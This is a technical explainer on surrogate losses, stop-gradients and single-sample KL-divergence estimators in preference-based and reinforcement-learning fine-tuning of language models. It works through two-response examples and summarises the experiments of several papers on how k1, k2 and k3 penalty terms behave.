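# Surrogate losses with stop-gradients and KL penalties for policy optimisation from pairwise preferences

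## Preferences, KL penalties and the gradient of an average over samples

Policy optimisation from pairwise preferences trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The model is the policy π_θ, a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, with network weights θ. In each round, the model generates responses, a human rater or an automatic judge compares them in pairs, and an optimiser adjusts θ so that its responses are preferred more often. A penalty, usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, keeps the policy close to a fixed reference model, which is usually the supervised fine-tuned model. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

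The objective is awkward to differentiate because it depends on sampled responses. Automatic differentiation records the operations that compute the loss from θ, then applies the chain rule backwards through them. Sampling breaks this record because it outputs token IDs, which carry no derivative. Implementing the objective directly therefore gives a wrong update, or in some cases none. The common remedy is a surrogate loss, a scalar whose derivative is the desired update but whose value need not equal the objective. Stop-gradient operations in the surrogate loss treat certain quantities as constants, and the choice of those quantities determines what the training run optimises.

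### Preference functions and cycles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its common form, begins by turning comparisons into scores. It fits a reward model r under the Bradley–Terry assumption that y beats y' with probability σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ is the logistic function, and then trains the policy to earn a high reward. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the comparisons as they are. Their basic object is a preference function P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y' as a response to x. It satisfies P(y ≻ y') = 1 − P(y' ≻ y), so a response beats itself with probability 1/2. (The prompt x plays no part in the algebra below, and the formulas leave it out.) Averaging over the responses of two policies gives the probability that one policy beats the other:

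P(π ≻ π') = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y')

A preference function, unlike a score, need not put responses in order. Munos and colleagues show this with a classic set of dice. One policy picks uniformly from the numbers 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7, and the higher number wins. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. No assignment of one score to each policy can reproduce this cycle.

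Averaging over raters can produce cyclic preferences even when each rater's preferences are consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three responses y₃, y₁, y₂ from best to worst, another ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁, and a third ranks them y₁, y₂, y₃. A rater picked at random prefers y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃, and y₃ to y₁, each with probability 2/3. The case for a preference function therefore doesn't depend on whether individual people have cyclic preferences, which has long been disputed.

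Munos and colleagues use a similar population to show what reward maximisation does with such data. Their raters fall into three types of almost equal number, whose combined preferences form a cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, the fitted reward is slightly higher for one response than for the rest, and the policy with the highest expected reward always gives that response. If the same type is slightly more common, the optimal policy always gives a different response. The equilibrium policy, defined below, keeps the probability of each response close to one third and changes smoothly with the mix of raters. The example is invented and shows that this can happen, but not how often.

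Maximising expected reward and maximising the probability of winning a comparison can favour different policies, even when the Bradley–Terry model fits every comparison exactly. In another of their examples, the scores of responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give y₁ twice the probability of y₂. Under that constraint, mixing y₁ and y₂ in proportions 2/3 and 1/3 gives the highest expected reward. Always answering y₃ earns less reward but beats the mixture with probability 50/99. A KL penalty is a soft constraint of this kind, so the choice between the two objectives still matters in penalised training.

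When Bradley–Terry cannot fit the preferences, the best-fitting reward changes with the distribution of responses in the training data, whereas a perfectly fitted preference function would not. With finite data, this advantage is only partial. On one summarisation dataset, Munos and colleagues measured a small gap in peak test accuracy, with about 0.78 for a preference model and 0.76 for a reward model of the same size.

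### The regularised preference game

When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response, so it makes sense to look for a policy that no other policy beats. This is a game theory problem in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability of winning the comparison. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work by Dudík and others in 2015 on dueling bandits, a class of learning problems in which the only feedback is which of two actions won.

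The regularised version charges each player for leaving the reference policy π_ref. With penalty weight β > 0, the payoff to the player who chooses π is

P_β(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π'‖π_ref)

where KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses from π. The two players' payoffs always add up to one. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and since the game is symmetric both players can use the same policy, π★, also known as the von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one equilibrium exists. Their argument compares two candidates: the preference terms cancel, and what remains is −β times a sum of KL divergences between the candidates, which equilibrium forces to be zero. Without the penalty uniqueness can fail. If every comparison is a coin toss, for instance, every policy is an equilibrium.

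Tiapkin and colleagues measure the distance of a policy from this solution by its suboptimality, or exploitability:

SubOpt_β(π) = 1/2 − min over π' of P_β(π ≻ π')

This is the amount by which the most damaging opponent exceeds an even score, and it is zero only at the equilibrium.

The term β KL(π'‖π_ref) in the payoff keeps the game symmetric, but it has no effect on how a player should move. A player who controls π cannot alter the opponent's divergence from the reference, so that term is a constant and its derivative with respect to θ is zero. What is left to climb is

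P(π_θ ≻ π') − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

Munos and colleagues use this shorter payoff in their uniqueness proof. Tiapkin and colleagues write it as a cost to minimise, P(π' ≻ π) + β KL(π‖π_ref), which has the same best responses. The simplification is valid only if the opponent stays fixed while the player's policy changes, so this condition needs checking when the opponent is a copy of the policy being trained.

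Against a fixed opponent, the shorter payoff has the form of an ordinary KL-regularised reward problem in which the reward of y is its probability of winning. The solution to such a problem is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(reward/β), so at the equilibrium π★(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π★)/β). This formula characterises the equilibrium but doesn't give an algorithm for finding it, because π★ appears on both sides. The normalising sum is also infeasible to compute, because it runs over all possible texts. Practical methods therefore take gradient steps on samples.

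### From an average to a gradient

Both terms of the payoff are averages over responses from π_θ. Write such an average as J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) f(y, θ), where f may itself depend on θ. The product rule gives

∇J = Σ_y [ f(y, θ) ∇π_θ(y) + π_θ(y) ∇f(y, θ) ]

The factor ∇π_θ(y) is not a probability, so the sum is not yet something that samples can estimate. Substituting ∇π_θ(y) = π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y) repairs this:

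∇J = E[ f(y, θ) ∇log π_θ(y) + ∇f(y, θ) ], with y ∼ π_θ

The vector ∇log π_θ(y) is the score function, and the term containing it accounts for how θ changes the probability of each response. The other term, ∇f, comes from differentiating f with the response held fixed. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, give the same two-part formula for a general random variable. They also note that the score-function term remains valid when the random variable is discrete, as text is, and requires only the sampled value of f. It can therefore be used with human ratings, which need not be differentiable. However, the resulting estimates have high variance, which tends to grow with the number of sampled variables.

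Suppose a programmer samples n responses, computes the mean of f(y_i, θ), and uses automatic differentiation to get its gradient. The software treats the responses as fixed data, so it returns the mean of ∇f(y_i, θ) and omits the score-function part. For the win probability, f is a number from a judge that doesn't depend on θ, so the gradient is zero and provides no training signal. For the KL penalty, f is log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)), whose derivative, ∇log π_θ(y), averages to zero. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found losses that differentiate a sampled KL estimate in open-source projects for training language models, including the widely used TRL library.

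The missing part comes back with a different loss. Let w(y) be the weight that should multiply the score function, and let sg(·) be the stop-gradient, an operation that returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The loss

sg(w(y)) · log π_θ(y)

has derivative w(y) ∇log π_θ(y), which is the score-function term. (Optimisers minimise, so code puts a minus sign in front when w is something to increase.) The value of this expression, a win probability times a log-probability, measures nothing of interest, and a plot of it during training does not show progress. For the regularised game Munos and colleagues use the weight

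w(y) = P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))

where y' is a response from the opponent. It can leave out the integrand part of the KL gradient because that part averages to zero.

The 1/2 in this weight is a baseline, a number subtracted to reduce noise. It changes no average, because probabilities sum to one whatever θ is:

E[ b ∇log π_θ(y) ] = b Σ_y ∇π_θ(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The baseline b can be any value that does not depend on the sampled y. Munos and colleagues choose 1/2 because it is the probability that a response beats itself. Using a constant also avoids training a separate network to predict the baseline, as is often done in reinforcement learning.

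### Two responses and one logit

We can check all of this by hand in a model with two possible responses, a and b. A single parameter θ, the logit, sets π_θ(a) = σ(θ). The current policy has π(a) = 0.8, so θ = log 4 ≈ 1.386. The reference policy is uniform, with π_ref(a) = 0.5, and raters prefer a to b with probability P(a ≻ b) = 0.7. The score function is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for response a and −0.8 for response b.

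Let the opponent be a frozen copy of the current policy. Response a beats it with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, and response b beats it with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34. Raising θ shifts probability from b to a at the rate π(a)π(b) = 0.16, and each unit of that shift is worth 0.54 − 0.34 = 0.2. The gradient of the win probability is therefore 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032. Sampling pairs gives the same answer on average:

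| y | y' | Probability of pair | Score of y | P(y ≻ y') × score | (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2) × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| a | b | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| b | a | 0.16 | −0.8 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| b | b | 0.04 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

With the baseline, a pair of identical responses correctly contributes nothing, since it carries no information about which response is better. The standard deviation of a single-pair estimate falls from 0.155 to 0.058, which is still larger than the gradient. This is one reason training averages over large batches.

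The baseline 1/2 is convenient but does not minimise the variance. For a single parameter, Schulman and colleagues give the variance-minimising constant as the average of f weighted by the squared score, which is 0.38 here. If the weight is each response's exact probability of beating the frozen policy, this constant makes both responses contribute 0.032, which removes the noise. A constant that removes the noise always exists with one parameter and two outcomes, but not for a language model.

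The example's equilibrium also has a simple form. Response a is ahead of response b by 0.2 whatever the opponent does, so the formula for π★ gives a logit of 0.2/β. At β = 0.1, π★(a) ≈ 0.88, and the current policy, which chooses a with probability 0.8, has a suboptimality of about 0.0027. At β ≈ 0.144, the current policy is itself the equilibrium, because the pull towards the preferred response exactly balances the pull towards the reference.

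### Two uses of stop-gradient

The stop-gradient operation is called "detach" in PyTorch and "stop_gradient" in TensorFlow. It has two uses in preference optimisation, and mistakes in the two uses have different consequences.

One use of the stop-gradient is to hold the weight w(y) constant during differentiation. The win probability in w(y) is already constant, but the log-ratio log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) depends on θ. Without the stop-gradient, the product rule adds the term −β log π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y), whose average is β times the gradient of the policy's entropy. Training then rewards spread-out policies as well as penalising distance from the reference. In the two-response example, where the reference is uniform, the extra term equals the gradient of the KL penalty, so the run behaves as though β were doubled and raises no error.

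A stop-gradient can also freeze a policy. In self-play the opponent is the current policy, so θ appears on both sides of the comparison. Differentiating both sides in the example adds −0.032 from the opponent's side to 0.032 from the player's, for a total of exactly 0. The total must be 0 because a policy beats itself half the time, so P(π_θ ≻ π_θ) = 1/2 for every θ. The penalties cancel as well, so P_β(π_θ ≻ π_θ) is also 1/2. Self-play can make progress only if the opponent is held fixed during each step. Munos and colleagues put a stop-gradient on the opponent in their gradient formula, and Tiapkin and colleagues differentiate the value of a policy against a competitor with respect to the policy alone.

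A stop-gradient can also apply to the sampling distribution of a loss. Tiapkin and colleagues write the loss of Online IPO, a preference method that compares pairs of the policy's own responses, as an average over y, y' ∼ sg(π_θ). Here sg means that the derivative acts on the expression inside the average and ignores how θ affects which pairs are sampled. This needs no extra code, because ordinary sampling already discards that derivative. The formula still has to include sg, because a reader who differentiated it without sg would get a score-function term that the program never computes.

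### Where the technique comes from, and its limit

The score-function estimator has several names because several fields found it independently. Schulman and colleagues list "likelihood ratio" among them, along with REINFORCE, which they credit to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams on reinforcement learning in neural networks. They contributed a general method for building a surrogate loss from a computation described as a graph of inputs, deterministic steps and random steps, in which some nodes are costs. The loss is the sum of the costs plus, for each random step, the log-probability of the sampled outcome times the sum of all costs downstream of it, with the downstream costs held constant in that product. Backpropagation through this loss gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected cost. They note that replacing the log-probability with the ratio of the outcome's probability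 to a frozen copy of itself leaves the gradient unchanged.

Such a loss is correct only for the first derivative. Freezing the weight preserves its value but removes its dependence on θ, which contributes to the second derivative. In the two-response example, the true second derivative of the win probability against the frozen opponent is −0.0192. On average, differentiating the surrogate twice gives −0.08 without the baseline and 0 with it, although both versions give the same gradient.

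Applying the surrogate recipe again to the gradient estimate can give the wrong second derivative. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) show this in *DiCE* with a variable x that is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, and a cost of 1 − θ when x = 1 and 1 + θ when x = 0. The expected cost has second derivative −4, but applying the recipe twice gives −2. They trace the error to the cost's direct dependence on θ and warn that it arises whenever an objective contains a regulariser that depends on both θ and the samples. A KL penalty on the policy is such a regulariser.

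Their solution multiplies each cost by exp(τ − sg(τ)), where τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the random steps that influence the cost. The factor evaluates to 1, so the loss keeps the value of the objective, and each differentiation introduces another score function. The factor can also be written as p/sg(p), with p = exp(τ). *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) differentiates (p/sg(p)) · f once and recovers both terms of the gradient, f ∇log p + ∇f. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) extended the approach to learned value estimates, which trade bias against variance in derivatives of any order.

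Higher derivatives matter when an algorithm differentiates through another agent's learning. Foerster and colleagues trained agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that anticipate the opponent's next gradient step and differentiate through it, instead of treating the opponent as fixed. With the DiCE objective, their agents found cooperative strategies at a batch size of 64. An earlier implementation did not learn stably at that size and needed batches of around 4,000. Preference optimisation for language models ordinarily takes one derivative, updates θ and samples again, so the simpler surrogate is enough.

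### Reference, target and opponent

Up to three other policies can appear in the update of π_θ, and two of them may be old copies of π_θ itself, which invites confusion. An objective that contains all three is

P(π_θ ≻ π_opponent) − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − β_target KL(π_θ‖π_target)

The reference policy π_ref stays fixed for the whole run. Its penalty is part of the definition of the game, so changing the reference changes the equilibrium. The target policy π_target is a second anchor, which moves during training. It may be the policy from an earlier stage of training or an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters, updated by θ_target ← (1 − κ)θ_target + κθ with a small κ. Tiapkin and colleagues add it to the reference penalty to steady the path towards the equilibrium. The opponent supplies the response y' that the policy has to beat. Munos and colleagues try three opponents: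 the current policy, a mixture of the current policy and the reference, and a policy whose parameters are a moving average of past parameters.

A moving average of the policy can serve as an anchor in one algorithm and as an opponent in another. As an anchor, it adds −β_target log(π_θ(y)/π_target(y)) to the weight on the score function, which pulls the policy back towards its recent past. As an opponent, it changes only the win probability P(y ≻ y') in that weight and does not pull the policy back.

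In the two-response example, the choice of opponent doesn't affect the gradient, because a leads b by 0.2 against any policy and the gradient is always 0.032. The choice can matter only with three or more responses. In the cycle of the three raters above, if the opponent always answers y₁, the policy should reinforce y₃ and suppress y₂. If the opponent always answers y₂, the policy should reinforce y₁ and suppress y₃.

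## The KL penalty written as a loss term

Many training programs add the KL penalty to the loss instead of putting it into the weight w(y). They estimate KL(π_θ‖π_ref) from the sampled responses, multiply the estimate by β, add it to the loss and compute the gradient by automatic differentiation. Whether the gradient is correct depends on the estimator, because even an accurate estimate of a divergence can have a derivative that is wrong, or zero, on average.

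### Three estimates from one response

John Schulman described the three estimates in common use in a blog post of 2020. Each needs a single response y drawn from π_θ:

k1 = log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))

k2 = k1²/2

k3 = k1 + π_ref(y)/π_θ(y) − 1

The average of k1 is KL(π_θ‖π_ref) by definition, so k1 is unbiased. It is also noisy, and it is negative whenever the policy gives a response less probability than the reference does, although the divergence is never negative. The estimate k3 adds the control variate π_ref(y)/π_θ(y) − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero because the average of π_ref(y)/π_θ(y) over responses from π_θ is the sum of π_ref(y), which is 1. So k3 is also unbiased, and the added term usually cancels some of the noise and keeps k3 from being negative. The estimate k2 is biased, but *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes that its average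 agrees with the divergence to second order when the policies are close.

In the two-response example, where π(a) = 0.8 and the reference is uniform, the exact divergence is 0.1927. k1 and k3 both average to this value, with single-response standard deviations of 0.55 and 0.20. k2 averages 0.1723, about 11% too low, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Tang and Munos saw the same trade-off between bias and variance in simulations with 100 possible responses. With few samples, k2 had a smaller error than k1, but its bias stopped it from improving as samples accumulated. Overall, k3 was more accurate than k1. k3 is therefore a sensible choice for monitoring a training run.

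### The gradients of the three estimates

Automatic differentiation holds y fixed, and π_ref does not depend on θ. The chain rule then gives

∇k1 = ∇log π_θ(y)

∇k2 = k1 ∇log π_θ(y)

∇k3 = (1 − π_ref(y)/π_θ(y)) ∇log π_θ(y)

The first line is the score function, which averages to zero, so k1 as a loss term does not move the policy towards the reference on average. The second line is the log-ratio times the score function, and its average is ∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref). In the third line, the term from the 1 averages to zero, which leaves −Σ_y π_ref(y) ∇log π_θ(y). This is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π_θ), the divergence with its arguments swapped.

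| Loss term | Derivative for response a | Derivative for response b | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.2218 |
| k3 | 0.075 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Exact KL(π_θ‖π_ref) | | | 0.2218 |

Differentiating k2 sample by sample gives the correct gradient of the KL divergence on average, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence. Doing the same with the unbiased estimates k1 and k3 gives the wrong gradient. Sample-by-sample differentiation ignores the effect of θ on which responses the policy generates, so for each estimate k it omits the term E[k ∇log π_θ(y)], the covariance between the estimate and the score function. For k2, this omission cancels the error from its bias and leaves the gradient of the divergence. For k1 and k3, the omitted term is part of the gradient of the divergence, and for k1 it is the entire gradient.

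The surrogate sg(k1) · log π_θ(y) also has the derivative k1 ∇log π_θ(y). Its gradient matches that of k2 for every response, not only on average, so both losses give the optimiser the same updates and differ only in their printed values.

The k3 gradient multiplies the score function by 1 − exp(−k1), whereas the correct factor is k1. The two factors are nearly equal when k1 is small, so the swap of arguments matters little there. At π(a) = 0.55 in the example, k2 gives a gradient of 0.0497 and k3 gives 0.0500. The gap grows as k1 moves away from zero. If the policy gives a response e⁵ times the probability that the reference gives it, the correct factor is 5, but the k3 factor is 0.99 and can never exceed 1. If the reference gives the response e⁵ times the probability that the policy gives it, the correct factor is −5 and the k3 factor is about −147. As a loss, k3 therefore has only a weak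 corrective effect on responses that are much more likely under the policy than under the reference, and it produces rare, very large gradients from responses that are much less likely.

### The policy that each version reaches

Suppose each response earns a fixed reward r(y), for instance its probability of beating a frozen opponent. With a correct penalty the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). With k3 as the loss term, training instead approaches the optimum for a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π_θ), for which Tang and Munos give the formula

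π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A response with a low reward keeps a share that shrinks in proportion to β, where the correct formula makes it shrink exponentially in 1/β. With k1 as the loss term there is no penalty on average, and the policy heads for the response with the highest reward.

In the two-response example a leads b by 0.2 whatever the opponent does, so these formulas also give the outcome of self-play. The probability of a at the end of training is then:

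| β | k2, or sg(k1) · log π_θ | k3 | k1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5498 | 0.5495 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.809 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.999999998 | 0.976 | 1 |

When the penalty is strong, k3 and the correct version give indistinguishable results. With a weak penalty, response b ends up with a probability of 2.4% under k3 and two in a billion under the correct version. Either outcome could be a defensible goal for training, but only the correct version gives the equilibrium of the regularised preference game. In a larger game, self-play with k3 on whole responses would have its fixed point where π(y) = βπ_ref(y)/(λ − P(y ≻ π)), which is the equilibrium of a game with a different penalty.

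### Loss terms with the right value and the right gradient

None of the three estimates has both an unbiased value and the gradient of KL(π_θ‖π_ref). A stop-gradient can combine the value of one expression with the derivative of another. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) does this with a term called k3+:

k3+ = k2 − sg(k2) + sg(k3)

The two copies of k2 cancel in value and leave k3, while only the unfrozen copy of k2 has a derivative.

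*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) achieves the same result with the factor that DiCE uses, ρ = π_θ(y)/sg(π_θ(y)). Multiplying k3 by ρ restores the part of the gradient that plain differentiation loses, so the average gradient in the example changes from 0.3 to 0.2218. The simpler product ρ · sg(k1) also works. For penalising KL(π_ref‖π_θ) instead, the paper gives sg(π_ref/π_θ) · log(π_ref/π_θ) + log ρ. This has the same derivative as k3 for every response, but its value estimates the divergence that the optimiser reduces, which is 0.223 in the example, where k3 would give 0.193.

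When there are few enough outcomes, a program can sum π_θ(y) log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) over all of them instead of sampling. The probabilities then appear explicitly in the loss, so differentiating it gives the correct gradient. This is possible for a single token, but storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position takes a lot of memory. Zhang and Ba put modern vocabularies at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, so they sum exactly over the k most likely tokens and estimate the rest from one additional sampled token.

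The hybrid loss has an unbiased value but a biased gradient. The derivative of π log(π/π_ref) includes a ∇π term, which cancels only when summed over the whole vocabulary. The exact part of the hybrid includes this term for the k most likely tokens, but the sampled part omits it for the rest, so the loss also pushes probability away from the k most likely tokens. Subtracting Σ(π_θ − sg(π_θ)) over those k tokens, which is zero in value, removes the extra push.

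### From a response to its tokens

A response is a sequence of tokens y₁, …, y_T, and its log-probability is the sum of each token's log-probability given the tokens before it. The log-ratio of token t is ℓ_t = log π_θ − log π_ref, evaluated for that token in its context. The KL divergence between the two distributions over whole responses is the average of Σ_t ℓ_t over responses sampled from π_θ. It also equals the expected sum, over the same responses, of the divergences between the next-token distributions at each position.

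If we compute a KL loss at each token and add them up, the average gradient is only the average of Σ_t ℓ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t), even if every token uses k2. Tang and Munos call this a partial gradient. It accounts for how token t differs from the reference at its own position, but not for how the choice of token t affects which continuations follow, when the policy may diverge from the reference more in some continuations than in others.

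Adding a second token to the two-response example shows the size of the omission. Let a and b be the first tokens, and suppose the policy's distribution over the second token has a divergence of 0.5 from the reference after a and none after b. Raising θ increases the probability of a at the rate 0.16, so it raises the expected divergence at the second token at the rate 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08. The full gradient is 0.2218 + 0.08 = 0.3018, but the token-level loss gives 0.2218. If the divergence of 0.5 followed b instead, the full gradient would be 0.1418 and the token-level loss would still give 0.2218. In a response of several hundred tokens, the part of the gradient that comes from later positions can outweigh the rest.

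Treating the whole response as one outcome gives the full gradient. The product

(Σ_s ℓ_s) (Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t))

is an unbiased estimate, though a noisy one. Half of its cross terms are pure noise. The log-ratio of an earlier token is already settled when the policy samples token t, and the score function of token t averages to zero given everything before it. Removing those terms leaves what Tang and Munos call the cumulative form:

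Σ_t (Σ_{s≥t} ℓ_s) ∇log π_θ(y_t)

The gradient of each token's log-probability is now weighted by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward. The corresponding surrogate loss is Σ_t sg(Σ_{s≥t} ℓ_s) · log π_θ(y_t).

Subtracting a baseline from the log-ratio of the whole response also reduces noise. The divergence itself is a near-optimal baseline, but no one can compute it for text. For each of n responses to a prompt, the average log-ratio of the other n − 1 approximates the divergence, and this leave-one-out baseline introduces no bias.

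Differentiating ½(Σ_t ℓ_t)² gives the full-sequence gradient, while differentiating Σ_t ½ℓ_t², with the square inside the sum, gives the token-level one. The result is harder to interpret when k3 is used at each token. Each position contributes the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π_θ) for the next token, but the contexts come from π_θ, whereas the sequence-level KL(π_ref‖π_θ) would need contexts from π_ref. Tang and Munos point out that the sum is not even a partial gradient of a sequence-level divergence in either direction.

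### Small and large divergence

Tang and Munos first tested the consequences on bandit problems, in which the policy picks one of 100 options and the exact gradient is available for comparison. They drew the reference's logits at random, added random noise to get the initial policy, used four samples per update by default and repeated each experiment 100 times. When the only aim was to reduce KL(π_θ‖π_ref), the correct gradient reduced it, and differentiating k3 did too, but more slowly. Differentiating k1 increased it, probably because updates that are pure noise make the parameters drift randomly.

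They then gave each option a random reward and started the policy at the reference. With the correct estimate, the policy moved towards the optimum and got closer with more samples per update. Differentiating k1 or k3 left the policy no closer to the optimum than it started. For k3, they also measured the distance to the optimum for a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π_θ), and the policy converged to that one.

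The language-model experiments used Llama 3 models and the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained with its initial version as the reference, and it earned a reward when its final answer matched the solution. At β = 0.001, k3 and the correct estimate gave similar curves of reward against divergence. Differentiating k1 gave the least reward for a given divergence at every β tested. The paper suggests that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the direction of the divergence hardly mattered, which is consistent with the two gradients agreeing when log-ratios are small.

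In the other experiment, which began with a large divergence, an 8B model was trained to imitate a 70B reference model by minimising KL(π_θ‖π_ref) on the 8B model's own responses, a procedure known as on-policy distillation. Among the token-level losses, the correct one steadily reduced the sequence-level divergence, while k3 made little progress. The full-sequence gradient did better than both, and the cumulative form and the leave-one-out baseline each improved it further. The saturating factor may explain why k3 failed. Wherever the small model writes tokens to which the large one assigns very low probability, the factor is close to 1 regardless of how low that probability is, and a constant factor contributes zero gradient on average.

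The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to k3 by design, since it plots a divergence that k3 does not minimise. However, a programmer would expect a KL(π_θ‖π_ref) loss to reduce that divergence. The language-model results are training curves, and long reinforcement learning runs, in which a policy can drift far from its reference, are left to later work.

### Penalties in the reward and penalties in the loss

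A KL estimate can enter training through the reward or the loss. Early RLHF systems subtracted it from the reward as a constant, so it contributed sg(k) ∇log π_θ(y) to the gradient. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced with the DeepSeekMath model in 2024, adds it to the loss and differentiates it. Putting the estimate in the reward keeps the sampling part of the gradient and discards the derivative of the estimate, while putting it in the loss does the reverse. For k1, putting it in the reward is correct because the discarded derivative is zero on average.

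Placing k3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference. The average gradient is then ∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ), which is 0.2218 − 0.3 = −0.078 in the two-response example and so has the wrong sign. This happens because k3 is largest for responses that are rarer under the policy than under the reference (0.584 for b, against 0.095 for a), and penalising them makes them rarer still. With two responses and a uniform reference, the sign is wrong for every policy except the reference itself.

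Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the k1 and k3 estimators, testing each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β between 0.05 and 1, five responses per problem and fresh samples for each update. The reward came from checking answers, so the experiments used no preference data.

| Estimate and place | Average gradient | Outcome of training |
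|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, highest accuracy |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | That of KL(π_ref‖π_θ) at each token | Stable, lower accuracy |

Using k1 in the loss can make training unstable because the term adds noise to every update but no signal, and the noise grows with β. Llama was unstable at three of the four values of β. Where training remained stable, Qwen performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected in theory.

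Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward was more accurate throughout. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative gain in accuracy was 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science. Putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss makes the gradient correct for k1 and k3. In a shorter run with Qwen at β = 0.1, both of these versions beat k3 in the loss alone, and the k3 version had the best results of all on the science questions. This is good evidence that k3 in the loss does worse because of its gradient and not because of something else about k3.

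It is less clear which fault matters, because moving from k3 in the loss to k1 in the reward changes the direction of the divergence and also replaces a token-level gradient with a sequence-level one. Accuracy is an indirect test of a penalty. Shah and colleagues found that a larger β lowered accuracy, and in a check on code reasoning the run with no KL penalty did best. A penalty that raises accuracy in such a setting may simply interfere less. They also measured KL(π_ref‖π_θ) and the policy's entropy during training. As one would expect, the divergence was lower with k3 in the loss and the entropy was lower with k1 in the reward, but they say that neither explains the gap in accuracy.

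They repeated the comparison with asynchronous training, where responses come from an older copy of the policy. All four gradients need further weighting to be correct in this setting. They trained Qwen3-4B with β = 0.005 on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The two options that had been stable before were stable again, and they also stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty. In a similar test on MATH, putting k1 in the reward again gave higher final accuracy than putting k3 in the loss.

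### A diffusion language model

Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked tokens over a series of steps, in no fixed order, and computing their exact log-probabilities takes too much computation. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) instead use a lower bound on the log-probability of the whole response. They compared k1, k2 and k3 as loss terms while training a model to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. With k2, the reward rose steadily to the highest level. With k1, it rose at first, then fluctuated sharply and fell to zero, as the estimated divergence dropped steeply to negative values and the gradients exploded. With k3, the reward stayed low, and the gradients had infrequent, extreme spikes in size.

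Here k3 exponentiates the log-ratio of an entire response, which grows with length. That alone produces spikes, so the result is weak evidence about the choice between KL(π_θ‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π_θ). A second experiment supports this reading. When Ou and colleagues replaced k3 with k2 in an existing token-by-token method, accuracy on Sudoku changed little, from 26.7% to 26.3% for answers of up to 128 tokens, from 24.1% to 23.1% for 256, and from 15.9% to 18.8% for 512. Their own method, with k2 on whole sequences, scored between 80.5% and 92.7%.

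### Whether k3 as a loss is a mistake

Tang and Munos call the differentiated k3 a bug. Their main argument concerns where its effect comes from. Multiply the control variate in k3 by any number c:

k1 + c (π_ref(y)/π_θ(y) − 1)

The average is KL(π_θ‖π_ref) for every c, so every version is an unbiased estimate. But the average gradient is c times ∇KL(π_ref‖π_θ), so choosing c to reduce noise in the estimate also unintentionally sets the strength of the penalty, and c = 0 switches it off. In the two-response example, c ≈ 0.74 removes all the noise and gives the correct gradient of 0.2218. This is because plain differentiation omits the covariance between the estimate and the score function, which is zero when the estimate has no noise. No constant c can remove all the noise for a language model.

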